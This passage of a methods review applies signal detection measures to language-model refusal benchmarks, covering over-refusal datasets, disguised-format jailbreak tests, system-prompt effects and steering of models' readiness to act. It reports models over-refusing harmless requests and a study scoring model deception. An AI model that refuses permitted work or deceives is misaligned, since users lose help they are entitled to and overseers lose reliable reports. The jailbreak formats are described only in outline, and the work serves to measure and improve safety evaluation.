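Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for deception in 16 models using prompts that give no reason to deceive. Each prompt lists who can contact whom among invented people, then asks whether one person can reach another through the chain. When the chain is complete, the correct answer is "yes", and when one link is missing, it is "no". The researchers' "deceptive intention score" starts from a ratio of correct answers:

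R₁ = P("yes" | complete chain) / P("no" | broken chain)

Wu and colleagues interpret a ratio above 1 as a hidden preference for completing chains. A preference for the word "yes" would also raise it, so they ask the reversed question, whether the first person *cannot* reach the second:

R₂ = P("no" | complete chain) / P("yes" | broken chain)

If s is the preference for completing chains and w is the preference for "yes", R₁ is proportional to s × w and R₂ to s/w. Multiplying them cancels w, so their geometric mean, √(R₁R₂), is proportional to s. The score is the logarithm of this mean, which equals the average of log R₁ and log R₂. This is the same calculation as averaging t₁ and t₂, but on a logarithmic scale.

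If "the chain is complete" counts as the "yes" answer, R₁ is the hit rate divided by the correct-rejection rate. These two rates are equal when c is 0, so the corrected score still measures response bias. The correction removes a bias towards a particular word, but not a bias towards one conclusion about the chain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this score alone cannot distinguish a deliberate lie from a systematic mistake.

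They therefore add a "deceptive behavior score", the share of broken-chain problems in which a model gets the full question wrong but correctly answers a shorter follow-up about the same missing link. The final score is again the geometric mean of the scores for the two wordings. With ten people in the chain, GPT-4o-mini scored .379 in the original wording and .584 in the reversed one, for a mean of .470. But o3-mini scored .000 and .104, so its geometric mean is 0, while its ordinary average is .052. Because a zero in either wording makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other score, both scores should appear beside the mean. The intention score has a related problem, because for a model that always answers "yes", R₁ is infinite and R₂ is 0, so their product is undefined.

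### Forced choice

A forced choice between a harmful request and its harmless counterpart needs no threshold, so a general reluctance to call things harmful cannot affect the score.

However, the format may change the behaviour under study. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares open and multiple-choice versions of questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Models often refused the open questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice ones. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they usually refused in open form as on those they never refused. A forced choice can therefore show what a model can distinguish, but not what it would refuse in conversation.

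### How three benchmarks build their harmless items

*XSTest* comes closest to changing a single fact between a safe question and its unsafe counterpart. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions by hand, 25 for each of ten ways in which a safe question can resemble an unsafe one. These include words with two meanings, violence in video games and private details about fictional characters. They then made each question unsafe with as small an edit as possible, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". This produced only 200 unsafe questions because, in the four types that concern discrimination or privacy, each unsafe question is the contrast for two safe ones.

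Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the writing of control prompts. The language model Mixtral wrote 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories. After removing duplicates, the researchers had it rewrite each one as five borderline but harmless prompts. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. If they flagged one, another model answered it, and the rewrite was kept if the voters judged the answer safe. The final dataset has 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts for comparison. The harmless and toxic prompts cover the same categories, but they are compared as whole sets rather than as matched pairs, so their topics match only loosely.

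JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same topic. Of the harmful requests, 55 are original and the rest come from earlier datasets. The paired topics match more closely than in OR-Bench, but the wording varies more than in XSTest. In the charity pair, for example, one request asks for a plan and the other for a description. None of the three benchmarks uses reversed wording or forced choice, so further tests are needed to separate a model's recognition of harm from its readiness to refuse.

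### How controls fail

Some harmless items are too obviously safe to be useful controls. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, asked four models 25 questions about definitions and facts, such as the chemical composition of sarin gas, and no model refused any of them. Cui and colleagues note that Llama-3-70b answers nearly all of XSTest's safe questions, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic over-refusal tests as close to saturated. If every model has a false-alarm rate near zero, the items cannot distinguish between them, and d' depends heavily on the correction for extreme rates.

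If the control items are too easy, differences between models may appear only on harder ones. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared models with copies stripped of their refusal mechanism, across six languages. Differences in refusal were mostly near zero on XSTest and the full OR-Bench but substantial on OR-Bench's hard subset. Researchers can check for this problem by trying the items on a reference model first and reporting refusals for each type of item. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) expanded JailbreakBench to 300 pairs and divided them into three sets of similar difficulty. Their starting model refused 18% to 19% of the harmless requests in each set, which left room for the rate to rise or fall.

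Differences in vocabulary or length can also let a classifier separate controls from harmful cases without detecting harm. Karne and Balaji kept their harmful and harmless instructions to similar lengths, 37 to 41 tokens (words or pieces of words). But a bag-of-words classifier, which sees which words occur but not their order, separated the controls from instructions whose harm was only implied with an AUROC of .97. In the three printed sets of examples, "please" appears in every control and in no harmful version. A high AUROC for a probe trained on these instructions is therefore poor evidence that the model represents harmful intent. Wording does not explain all of the probes' results, however, because their AUROC on implied harm fell by .20 to .27 after robot training, although the texts were the same.

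OR-Bench may have a similar leak. Cui and colleagues told Mixtral to avoid words such as "legal" and "safe" in its rewrites, but one of their published examples is a request for access to restricted data "in a legal and authorized manner".

If the controls are fair, a simple classifier trained on surface features should do no better than chance on new items. Dong and colleagues' humidifier questions passed this test with tools the classifier had not seen. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) applies the same idea to search results shown to a model in two framings. Eighteen surface features, such as the number and length of the results, predicted which answers would change between framings with an AUROC of .49, about chance. If the classifier beats chance, the evaluation needs new controls that use the same vocabulary as the harmful cases.

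When a harmful request is mislabeled as harmless, a correct refusal counts as a false alarm. Two annotators who did not know the intended labels saw harmful intent in 10% of Karne and Balaji's controls. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, which gives a d' of 3.7. If 10% of the requests labeled harmless are actually harmful, the model's measured false-alarm rate rises to about 11% and its measured d' falls to 2.9.

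For OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are toxic, assuming that 10% were toxic before it. In a set of 80,000, that would be 1,440 prompts, more than the hard subset contains. The hard subset consists of prompts that several leading models refused. Models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts, so the subset's share of wrong labels could be well above 1.8%.

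A prompt's label can also depend on context that the model no longer has. Yuan and colleagues wrote 600 prompts that are safe within a given scenario, such as an ethics course. But they gave the model the scenario only on the first turn of a 20-turn conversation and afterwards showed it at most its four latest replies, so a late refusal may be reasonable.

At least two people should label the items without knowing the intended answer, and researchers should report how often their labels agree. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes that JailbreakBench gives no agreement figure for individual prompts. Chao and colleagues report about 95% agreement among three experts on whether attacks had succeeded, but they acknowledge that some of their harmless requests are borderline. Researchers should also check the source of each refusal, because a separate filter may have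 blocked the prompt. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* attributes 73.7% of Claude Opus 5's apparent over-refusal on OR-Bench's hard subset to such a filter.

Finally, models have a higher false-alarm rate on items built to be confusing than in ordinary use. Claude-2.1 refused 73% of the full OR-Bench set and 99.8% of the hard subset. Cui and colleagues found that random samples of natural prompts produce very few refusals. They say the full set reflects normal use better than the hard subset does, but its prompts were also written to provoke refusals. Confusing items are useful for comparing how well models discriminate near the boundary, although models whose own refusals helped select the items are at a disadvantage. Estimating how often users will meet a needless refusal requires a separate sample of ordinary requests from the setting where the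 model will run.

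## Does a higher refusal rate mean a model recognises harm better?

A model can raise its refusal rate by recognising more harmful requests or by refusing more of everything. The second seems common. On Cui and colleagues' OR-Bench, models that refused toxic prompts more often usually refused harmless ones more often too. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* cites a rank correlation of .878 across 25 models, but warns against treating it as a general law because the prompts were synthetic and the models have since changed.

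Tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, usually contain no harmless requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found that three of five large models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain form. One possible explanation it gives is that the models refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Testing this requires harmless requests in the same format.

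### Four models and a disguised format

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They gave four small models with public weights JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on the same topics, each in plain text and in a disguised format. The models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Tülu-3-8B. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply was a refusal.

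Zhang and colleagues summarise each result with the harm gap, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. The last two columns of the table give d' and c, which were calculated from the published rates and are not in their paper.

| Model | Format | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | plain | .92 | .10 | +.82 | 2.69 | −0.06 |
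| Llama | disguised | .99 | .99 | .00 | 0.00 | −2.33 |
| Qwen | plain | .92 | .11 | +.81 | 2.63 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | disguised | .91 | .30 | +.61 | 1.87 | −0.41 |
| Tülu | plain | .95 | .16 | +.79 | 2.64 | −0.33 |
| Tülu | disguised | .93 | .48 | +.45 | 1.53 | −0.71 |
| Mistral | plain | .38 | .01 | +.37 | 2.02 | +1.32 |
| Mistral | disguised | .91 | .63 | +.28 | 1.01 | −0.84 |

In the disguised format, all four models refused between 91% and 99% of harmful requests. Four identical models would typically differ by about 4 points on 100 requests, so a spread of 8 is barely more than chance would produce. Refusals of harmless requests ranged much more widely, from 30% for Qwen to 99% for Llama. A benchmark made only of harmful requests would rank Llama first, even though Llama refused harmless requests just as often in this format.

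When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to decode the text, accuracy on harmful and harmless requests differed by no more than 2 points in 15 of 16 comparisons, so the models' refusals of harmless requests were not due to those requests being harder to read. Zhang and colleagues also read eleven papers on attacks that transform a request's text. Only one reported how often models wrongly flagged harmless requests in the attack format, and that rate reached 40%.

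### How the threshold affects the harm gap

The harm gap is easy to calculate and assumes nothing about the shape of the evidence but, like balanced accuracy, it depends on the threshold as well as on discrimination. For equal normal humps:

harm gap = H − FA = Φ(d'/2 − c) − Φ(−d'/2 − c)

For any positive d', the gap between the two rates is largest when c is 0, because the rates are close together when a model refuses almost everything or almost nothing. With a d' of 2, the gap is .68 when c is 0 but only .37 when c is +1.3.

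Mistral shows the effect. In plain text, it refused few requests of either kind (c = +1.3). Disguising the requests lowered c to −0.8 and halved d', from 2.0 to 1.0. But the harm gap fell only from +.37 to +.28, a change Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The high threshold was the main reason the gap was small in plain text, while the small gap in disguise was mainly due to poor discrimination. If c had been 0 in both formats, the same d' values would have given gaps of .69 and .39.

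The halving of Mistral's d' is uncertain too. Its plain-text false-alarm rate of .01 comes from a single refused harmless request. Two refusals would have made d' 1.7, and none would have made it 2.3 after the loglinear correction. The calculation also assumes that the distributions for harmful and harmless requests are equally wide. If they are not, both of Mistral's points could lie on a z-ROC line with a slope of 0.62, and only its threshold would have moved. That slope is within the range Cacioli found for language models' confidence in their answers.

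The evidence from Qwen and Tülu is firmer. When requests were disguised, both models refused slightly fewer harmful ones and many more harmless ones. A threshold shift alone would have moved both refusal rates in the same direction, so the models must have discriminated less well, whatever the shape of the harmful and harmless distributions.

Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests both rose to 99%. With only 100 requests of each kind, rates this close to the ceiling give an imprecise estimate of discrimination, and the 95% interval around Llama's d' of 0 runs from about −1 to +1. Zhang and colleagues also tried a second disguise, in which Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. These rates are far from the ceiling and give a d' of only about 0.5, so Llama discriminated poorly in at least one disguise.

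Tülu's results show that the refusal rate on harmful requests can be misleading by itself. In a run that included both disguises, Tülu refused 93% of harmful requests in the first disguise and 44% in the second. Its refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 51% to 6%. As a result, d' was almost the same in both disguises (1.45 and 1.40), while c rose from −0.75 to +0.85.

### Separating the template from the characters

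The disguised format adds a template that introduces the request as encoded text, and it also alters characters in the request. Comparing this format with plain text cannot show which change affects the model's behaviour, so Zhang and colleagues added a third condition with the template but unaltered characters. They ran all three conditions together, so the rates differ slightly from those above. The d' values are again calculated from the published rates.

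| Model | Gap, plain | Gap, template only | Gap, disguised | d', plain | d', template only | d', disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +.83 | +.16 | −.01 | 2.76 | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| Qwen | +.82 | +.80 | +.55 | 2.70 | 2.58 | 1.61 |
| Tülu | +.80 | +.52 | +.43 | 2.75 | 2.15 | 1.48 |
| Mistral | +.36 | +.48 | +.27 | 1.99 | 1.43 | 0.98 |

With the template alone, Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%, although every word was readable. Qwen's rose by one percentage point, and almost all of its loss came from the altered characters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the template does more damage in some models and the altered characters do more in others.

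The size of each part's effect depends on the measure. The template accounts for about four fifths of Llama's loss in harm gap but less than half of its loss in d'. Once Llama was refusing 83% of harmless requests, its gap could not fall much further. The template raised Mistral's harm gap from +.36 to +.48 but lowered its d' from 2.0 to 1.4. Mistral's c also moved from +1.3 to +0.5, so the larger gap probably reflects a threshold closer to the midpoint rather than better discrimination. Mistral's template-only result is the least reliable, because 38% of its replies quoted the request and the researchers' software could not distinguish normal quotation from mere repetition.

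### A training pipeline that reduced refusals

The developers of Tülu published versions of the model from three successive training stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Zhang and colleagues ran their test on each version.

Between the first stage and the last, refusals of harmless requests fell from 45% to 16% in plain text and from 79% to 48% in disguise. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 96% in plain text and from 99% to 94% in disguise. The harm gap, which is the difference between these two refusal rates, rose from +.55 to +.80 in plain text and from +.20 to +.46 in disguise, so the disguise reduced the gap by about as much in the final model as in the first. In disguise, refusals of harmful requests fell by only five (p = .06), while the 95% interval for the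 increase in the harm gap was .14 to .38. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a test with only harmful requests misses a large improvement.

Users would notice the drop in needless refusals, but it does not show that the model became better at recognising harm. All four refusal rates fell, as they would if the threshold had risen. After the loglinear correction, d' for plain-text requests was 2.7 at both the first and last stages, while c rose from −1.2 to −0.4. For disguised requests, d' went from 1.4 to 1.6 and c from −1.5 to −0.7. The margin of error on each change in d' is about 0.8 or more, so discrimination may have improved somewhat, but a change in threshold alone could also explain the data.

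Refusal rates are ambiguous in the same way in *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 mostly frontier models. *RefusalBench* has 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ in how dangerous the target protein is. It compares refusals of the most and least dangerous versions using Youden's J, another name for the harm gap. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all requests, more than any other model, but its J was only .04. Grok 4.20 refused 46.3% and had the highest J, .79. Grok's d' was also higher, at about 2.8 compared with about 0.3 for Kimi.

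The comparison between versions of Claude Opus is less clear. Versions 4.5 and 4.7 both refused every request in the most dangerous group, while refusals in the least dangerous group rose from 32.9% to 76.6%. J fell from .67 to .23, which Weidener and colleagues describe as a 65% reduction in discrimination quality. But once the hit rate is 100%, lowering the threshold can only add false alarms, so a lower threshold could produce the same figures without any loss of discrimination. A filter in Anthropic's service, rather than the model, could also be responsible for many of the refusals.

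J also depends on which harmful requests serve as the signal. Nemotron 3 Super refused only 6.8% of the most dangerous requests in these sets, which still had a research purpose, and its J with them as the signal is .06. It refused 89.3% of 15 separate requests that openly sought harm, and its J with those is .89.

### Limits of the four-model study

Zhang and colleagues cannot tell whether the first disguise makes models treat harmful and harmless requests alike or only pushes refusals of harmful requests to their ceiling. They say they would need a graded measure of refusal, or a model that refuses far fewer disguised harmful requests, to find out. The second disguise partly provides that lower refusal rate, but its results differ from the first's, and Mistral could not read it at all. The main comparison between models therefore relies on one disguise.

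The researchers also chose all their settings using the same 200 requests they report results on. Repeating a run changed the harm gap by .01 to .06. They make no claim about larger models.

The researchers do not know whether disguising a request destroys a model's internal representation of harm or leaves it intact but unused. They trained a probe on plain requests, and it appeared to separate harmful from harmless disguised requests almost perfectly. But these were disguised versions of its training requests, so the probe may have recognised individual requests instead of harm. With new requests its AUROC was between .62 and .81, and the researchers withdrew the result.

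### Seventy-two system prompts

Refusal rates also depend on the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation begins. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested whether these instructions change discrimination, the criterion or both. They wrote 72 prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking about unclear intent or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. Vague prompts named the priority, explicit prompts stated when it applied, and the third level added a fallback for uncertain cases.

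They calculated d' and c for each of 13 models in every combination of family and clarity. They then measured each factor's influence by partial η², the share of the variation that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. Model identity had by far the largest effect, with a partial η² of .914 for d' and .942 for c. The prompts had smaller effects, mainly on c. The table also shows their results for two subsets of the data.

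| Models and requests | Family, d' | Family, c | Clarity, d' | Clarity, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all available requests | .080 | .286 | .014 | .188 |
| Ten models with public weights, 850 requests | .063 | .360 | .002 | .260 |
| All 13 models, the same 28 requests | .060 | .215 | .013 | .098 |

The average c was +0.55 with the prompts that favour answering and +0.30 with those that favour refusing, and c fell for all 13 models. If d' stays at 2.4, this shift raises refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. A benchmark with only harmful requests would show an 8-point gain in safety.

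The partial η² values exaggerate the contrast between the two measures. The largest difference between families in average d' that Gupta and Tanwisuth report is 0.21, almost as large as the 0.25 difference in c. Because c is half the sum of two z-values and d' is their difference, random errors in the rates cause about twice as much spread in d' as in c. An effect of the same size therefore explains a smaller share of the variation in d'.

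Other results support the conclusion better. The shift in c between families went in the same direction for every model, while the direction of the difference in d' varied from model to model. Clarity also had a larger effect on c than on d'. Average c fell from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for prompts with a fallback, while average d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

However, c may have fallen because the prompts mentioned refusal rather than because they were clearer. None of the vague prompts uses the words "refuse" or "decline", but the versions with a fallback do in seven of the eight families. Even the fallback prompts that favour direct answers tell the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. Either way, instructions to refuse clearly harmful requests did not reliably improve d'.

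Changing the model can affect either measure. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the same analysis to agents, counting a decision not to act as "yes". A newer DeepSeek model had a higher c than its predecessor (0.76 against 0.49) but almost the same d' (1.32 against 1.27). It acted more readily but was hardly better at telling when to abstain. GPT-5.5 was better at this than GPT-5.4, with a d' of 1.78 against 1.37.

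### Checking the system-prompt result

The weakest data come from the three frontier models, which Gupta and Tanwisuth tested on only 28 to 30 requests because of the cost. Only eight of the 28 requests common to all models are harmful. With so few cases, the correction for extreme rates strongly affects d', so Gemini-3.1-Pro's 4.08 is not comparable with the 3.02 that Gemma-4-31B scored on 850 requests. The researchers also excluded empty responses that a provider had blocked, although to a user these are refusals. These problems don't undermine the result for system prompts, because the contrast between c and d' is larger among the ten models tested on the full set.

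The judge is a more serious concern. It was Llama-3.1-8B, one of the 13 models tested, and it was given only the replies, not the requests. It sorted replies into six categories, including compliance, refusal, clarification and safe help. A human rater labelled 105 replies from the frontier models and agreed with the final automated labels on 72. Agreement was good for refusals, at 18 of 21, but the judge matched only 5 of the 27 replies that the rater called safe help.

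Most of those disagreements leave d' unchanged, because the analysis counts only outright refusals as "yes". The judge labelled 15 of the 22 mismatched replies as compliance and one as clarification, and all three categories count as "no". Only the six it labelled as refusals moved from "no" to "yes". But if a system prompt makes mixed replies more common, the judge will make more errors, which could look like a change in the model's threshold.

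Clarifying questions also count as "no", even in reply to a harmful request. The prompts that favour clarification raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%, although three quarters of the test items behind those figures came from a benchmark of conflicting instructions, which the d' analysis leaves out. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, which gives a d' of 2.5 and a c of +0.4. If a new prompt turns a quarter of the refusals in each group into questions, the refusal rates fall to 60% and 3.75%, d' falls to 2.0 and c rises to +0.8, although the model provides no more harmful help than before. This could explain why the clarification prompts had a lower average d' (2.28) than the prompts that favour answering (2.46).

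### Scoring partial refusals and safe help

Many replies are neither a full refusal nor a full answer, and researchers score them differently. Under Gupta and Tanwisuth's main rule for mixed replies, a refusal that also offers a concrete alternative counts as safe help, so a model that declines a harmful request and suggests something safe is scored as a miss. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), Anthropic's models similarly had low refusal rates on unsafe prompts because the classifier counted pointing users to support resources as engagement, even though the replies did not provide the harmful help.

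By contrast, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) counts partial compliance as a form of refusal. Zhang and colleagues' judge also counts replies that only repeat the request or are irrelevant to it. When two other models relabelled a sample, they classified an estimated 63% and 49% of the judge's refusals as replies of this kind. In the first disguise, excluding the replies that only repeated the request barely changed the harm gap, but the refusal rates include many replies in which the model did not decline anything.

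Counting every non-refusal as harmful is the reverse mistake. A judge that Zhang and colleagues tested for detecting successful jailbreaks flagged 61% to 70% of replies to harmless requests in plain text. On harmful requests, the share it flagged was almost exactly one minus the refusal rate, so it added no information about harm.

The scoring rule can change d' as well as c. Across 18 of Weidener and colleagues' 19 models, a strict count gives refusal rates of 41.8% for the most dangerous requests and 20.0% for the least dangerous. Counting hedged or incomplete help as refusal raises these to 55.3% and 38.0%. This wider definition lowers c from +0.5 to +0.1, as expected, but it also lowers d' from 0.63 to 0.44, because the models gave hedged or incomplete help more often on the least dangerous requests than on the most dangerous ones. These d' values pool very different models, so they illustrate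 the effect of the scoring rule but do not describe any single model.

The counting rule matters far more for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% of the most dangerous requests under the strict count, but 81.3% if partial compliance counts as refusal. Whether its d' also rises depends on how often it partially complies with the least dangerous requests.

A graded scale removes the need to choose a single rule. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates replies from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a refusal that rejects even safe related requests. Using such ratings for both harmful and harmless requests would supply the several thresholds that an ROC curve needs. But a scale of refusal does not measure how much harm a reply could do. Weidener and colleagues note that partial compliance can mean anything from a full protocol with a disclaimer to a redirection towards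 harmless information. Maple and colleagues therefore score whether a reply treats the harmful act as acceptable separately from whether it gives practical help. A reply that condemns the act and then explains how to do it still gets the top score for practical help.

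## Can the answering tendency be moved while discrimination stays the same?

If discrimination and response bias are distinct, some interventions should change one without changing the other. Psychologists call this selective influence. Paying listeners for every tone they report should make them say "yes" more readily but should not improve their hearing. The evidence for language models is mixed so far. Gupta and Tanwisuth's system prompts mainly moved the criterion, while the temperature settings Cacioli tried also changed AUROC.

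### Telling the model the base rate

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether a stated base rate moves a language model's criterion, as it does a listener's. Six base models, trained only to continue text, and their post-trained versions, trained further as assistants, judged whether German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries came from a human or an AI. A sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI texts as 20%, 50% or 80%.

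Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% changes the odds of AI authorship from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal observer would add the same amount, ln 16 or 2.77, to the log-odds of "AI" for every text. The ranking of the texts would not change, and neither would d', which Laubrock calculates from AUROC.

Selective influence held approximately. The criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it could not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. Discrimination (d') changed by only 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction, but the 95% interval around the change excluded zero in 28 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about four. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a fair test, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and d' in three.

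The models did not use the base rate as an ideal observer would. The base models shifted their log-odds by 6% to 51% of the ideal amount. Five of the six post-trained models shifted theirs by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount, and the size of their shift varied from text to text. The shift also depended on how the base rate was worded. Post-trained Gemma 3 4B shifted its log-odds by 10.65 when the sentence gave the AI share first and by 5.61 when it gave the human share first, although both versions state the same fact.

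### A common scale for the decision to act

Dong and colleagues changed the models rather than the prompt, in a study of whether a model acts when it should. They started with When2Call, a benchmark in which a model must decide whether to call a software tool. Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini have almost the same balanced accuracy on it, .65 and .64, but gemma rarely calls the tool (criterion +0.76) and Phi usually does (criterion −0.64). Assuming normal distributions with equal variance, gemma calls the tool in roughly 40% of the cases that need it and 10% of those that don't, while Phi calls it in roughly 86% and 58%. Both have a d' of about 1, so gemma should call the tool more often and Phi less often.

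The criterion c is measured from the midpoint of whatever cases a benchmark contains, so its zero point differs between benchmarks. Dong and colleagues built their own test, FLIPACT, to provide a fixed zero. It consists of 1,880 questions like those about the humidifier. A rule computes how strongly the facts favour acting:

ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

Here v is the object's state, and the goal is 0. The tool changes v by an amount μ (from 1 to 3) in the direction δ (+1 or −1). The score ΔU is how much closer the tool brings the object to the goal. The correct answer is "yes" if ΔU is above 0.

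A very dry room has a v of −2. A humidifier adds 2 and brings v to 0, so the score is 2 − 0 = +2 and the answer is "yes". In a dangerously wet room with a v of +3, the same humidifier raises v to +5, so the score is 3 − 5 = −2 and the answer is "no". Asking about an industrial dehumidifier, which removes 3, in each room completes the group of four questions, called a quad. All four questions require the same knowledge of what the tools do, and only the state of the room determines which tool is right.

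With a score for each question, the researchers can fit a curve to a model's answers:

P("yes") = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The slope a measures discrimination, because a model with a steep curve changes its answer sharply as the evidence changes. The threshold τ is the score at which the curve reaches 50% "yes". A positive τ means the model is conservative, saying "yes" less often than the rule warrants.

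Two of Alibaba's models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-27B, have nearly the same a (0.58 and 0.57) but very different values of τ (+0.14 and +2.68). The last two columns of the table give the chance of a "yes" that each fitted curve implies for the quad.

| Room | Tool | Room afterwards | ΔU | Correct answer | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very dry (−2) | humidifier (+2) | 0 | +2 | yes | 75% | 40% |
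| very dry (−2) | dehumidifier (−3) | −5 | −3 | no | 14% | 4% |
| dangerously wet (+3) | humidifier (+2) | +5 | −2 | no | 22% | 6% |
| dangerously wet (+3) | dehumidifier (−3) | 0 | +3 | yes | 84% | 55% |

### What 44 models did

Dong and colleagues tested 44 models with public weights, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Within a family, larger models generally discriminated better. In Qwen3, for instance, discrimination (*a*) rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Size did not determine the threshold in the same way. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, equal in size, had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10.

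When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, 18 of the 21 whose threshold the researchers could estimate well were conservative (positive τ). In four of the 16 models that also answered the reversed wordings, including Qwen3.5-27B, this conservatism was mostly a preference for the word "no".

The fitted curve describes these answers only roughly. Models responded to the direction of the evidence but hardly to its size. The median share of "yes" answers was 13% at a score of −1, 40% at 0, 43% at +1 and 46% at +3. Every question with a score of 0 describes a tool that slightly overshoots the goal, such as an ice bath for someone who is slightly hot. In nine of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers didn't reach 50% at any score, so their τ is an extrapolation.

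A further problem is that τ mixes the criterion with discrimination. Suppose the z-values of the two rates are plotted against the evidence, with z(FA) at the average score of the harmful actions and z(H) at the average score of the helpful ones. Those averages lie 3.22 apart, with a midpoint of −0.09. A straight line through the two points crosses zero, which corresponds to 50% "yes", at:

τ ≈ −0.09 + 3.22 × c/d'

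This formula reproduces the fitted thresholds almost exactly, with a correlation of .999. A model with a c of +0.5 has a τ of 1.5 if its d' is 1, but only 0.7 if its d' is 2. A fall in τ can therefore come from better discrimination alone, so the value of a has to be checked too.

τ is also not a general measure of caution. A model's τ did not consistently predict its c on any of four other benchmarks, although its value of a predicted its d' on three of them, with correlations of about .7.

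### Steering the threshold

To move the threshold, Dong and colleagues first trained a probe to predict each model's own "yes" and "no" answers from its activations, without using labels for which answers were correct. They then used a technique called steering, adding the probe's direction to the activations while each model worked on When2Call.

Steering shifted all five models in the main test towards acting, but by very different amounts. Mistral-Small-24B's tool-call rate rose from 37% to 55%, and its c fell from +0.39 to −0.13. Phi-4's c fell only from −0.30 to −0.33, and that shift disappeared when the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the examples and measured its effect on the other half. In a larger group of 16 models, 11 shifted significantly towards acting, but only four passed all the checks, which included a comparison with random directions of the same size.

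These results are weak evidence that discrimination stayed the same, because the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value. Mistral's d' probably decreased, though by no more than 25%, because its accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points even though its threshold ended up closer to the midpoint, which should have raised accuracy.

### Training the threshold into the weights

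Distillation is a better test. The researchers trained an unsteered copy of each model to reproduce the steered copy's answers on half of the FLIPACT questions, then tested it on the other half. For comparison, they trained other copies on the correct answers.

| Model | a before | a distilled | a trained on correct answers | τ before | τ distilled | τ trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
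| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

Distillation lowered τ in all four models without a statistically significant change in a, but a may still have changed. The data rule out a change larger than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, but not for the other two models, and Mistral's estimated a fell by 0.17.

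The results on other benchmarks are more convincing. The distilled models became more inclined to act in all 23 scorable combinations of model and benchmark. On the five benchmarks where AUROC could be computed, every model's AUROC stayed within .02 of its original value.

One of these results shows why AUROC was the better measure. On QuestBench, which asks whether a problem contains enough information to solve it, distillation lowered Qwen3-8B's c by about 2. Its d' appeared to rise by 0.72, but its AUROC fell by .012. Because the slope of its z-ROC line was 1.42 rather than 1, moving the threshold along that line was enough to change d'.

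Balanced accuracy is highest when c is 0, so whether it rose or fell depended on where each model started. In all ten combinations where a model started conservative, making it readier to act raised balanced accuracy, by as much as six points. Where a model was already too ready to act, balanced accuracy usually fell. Mistral lost the most, about ten points on When2Tool, a benchmark that tests whether models recognize when a task needs a tool. It already said "yes" to nearly every task that needed one, so the shift could add little except false alarms.

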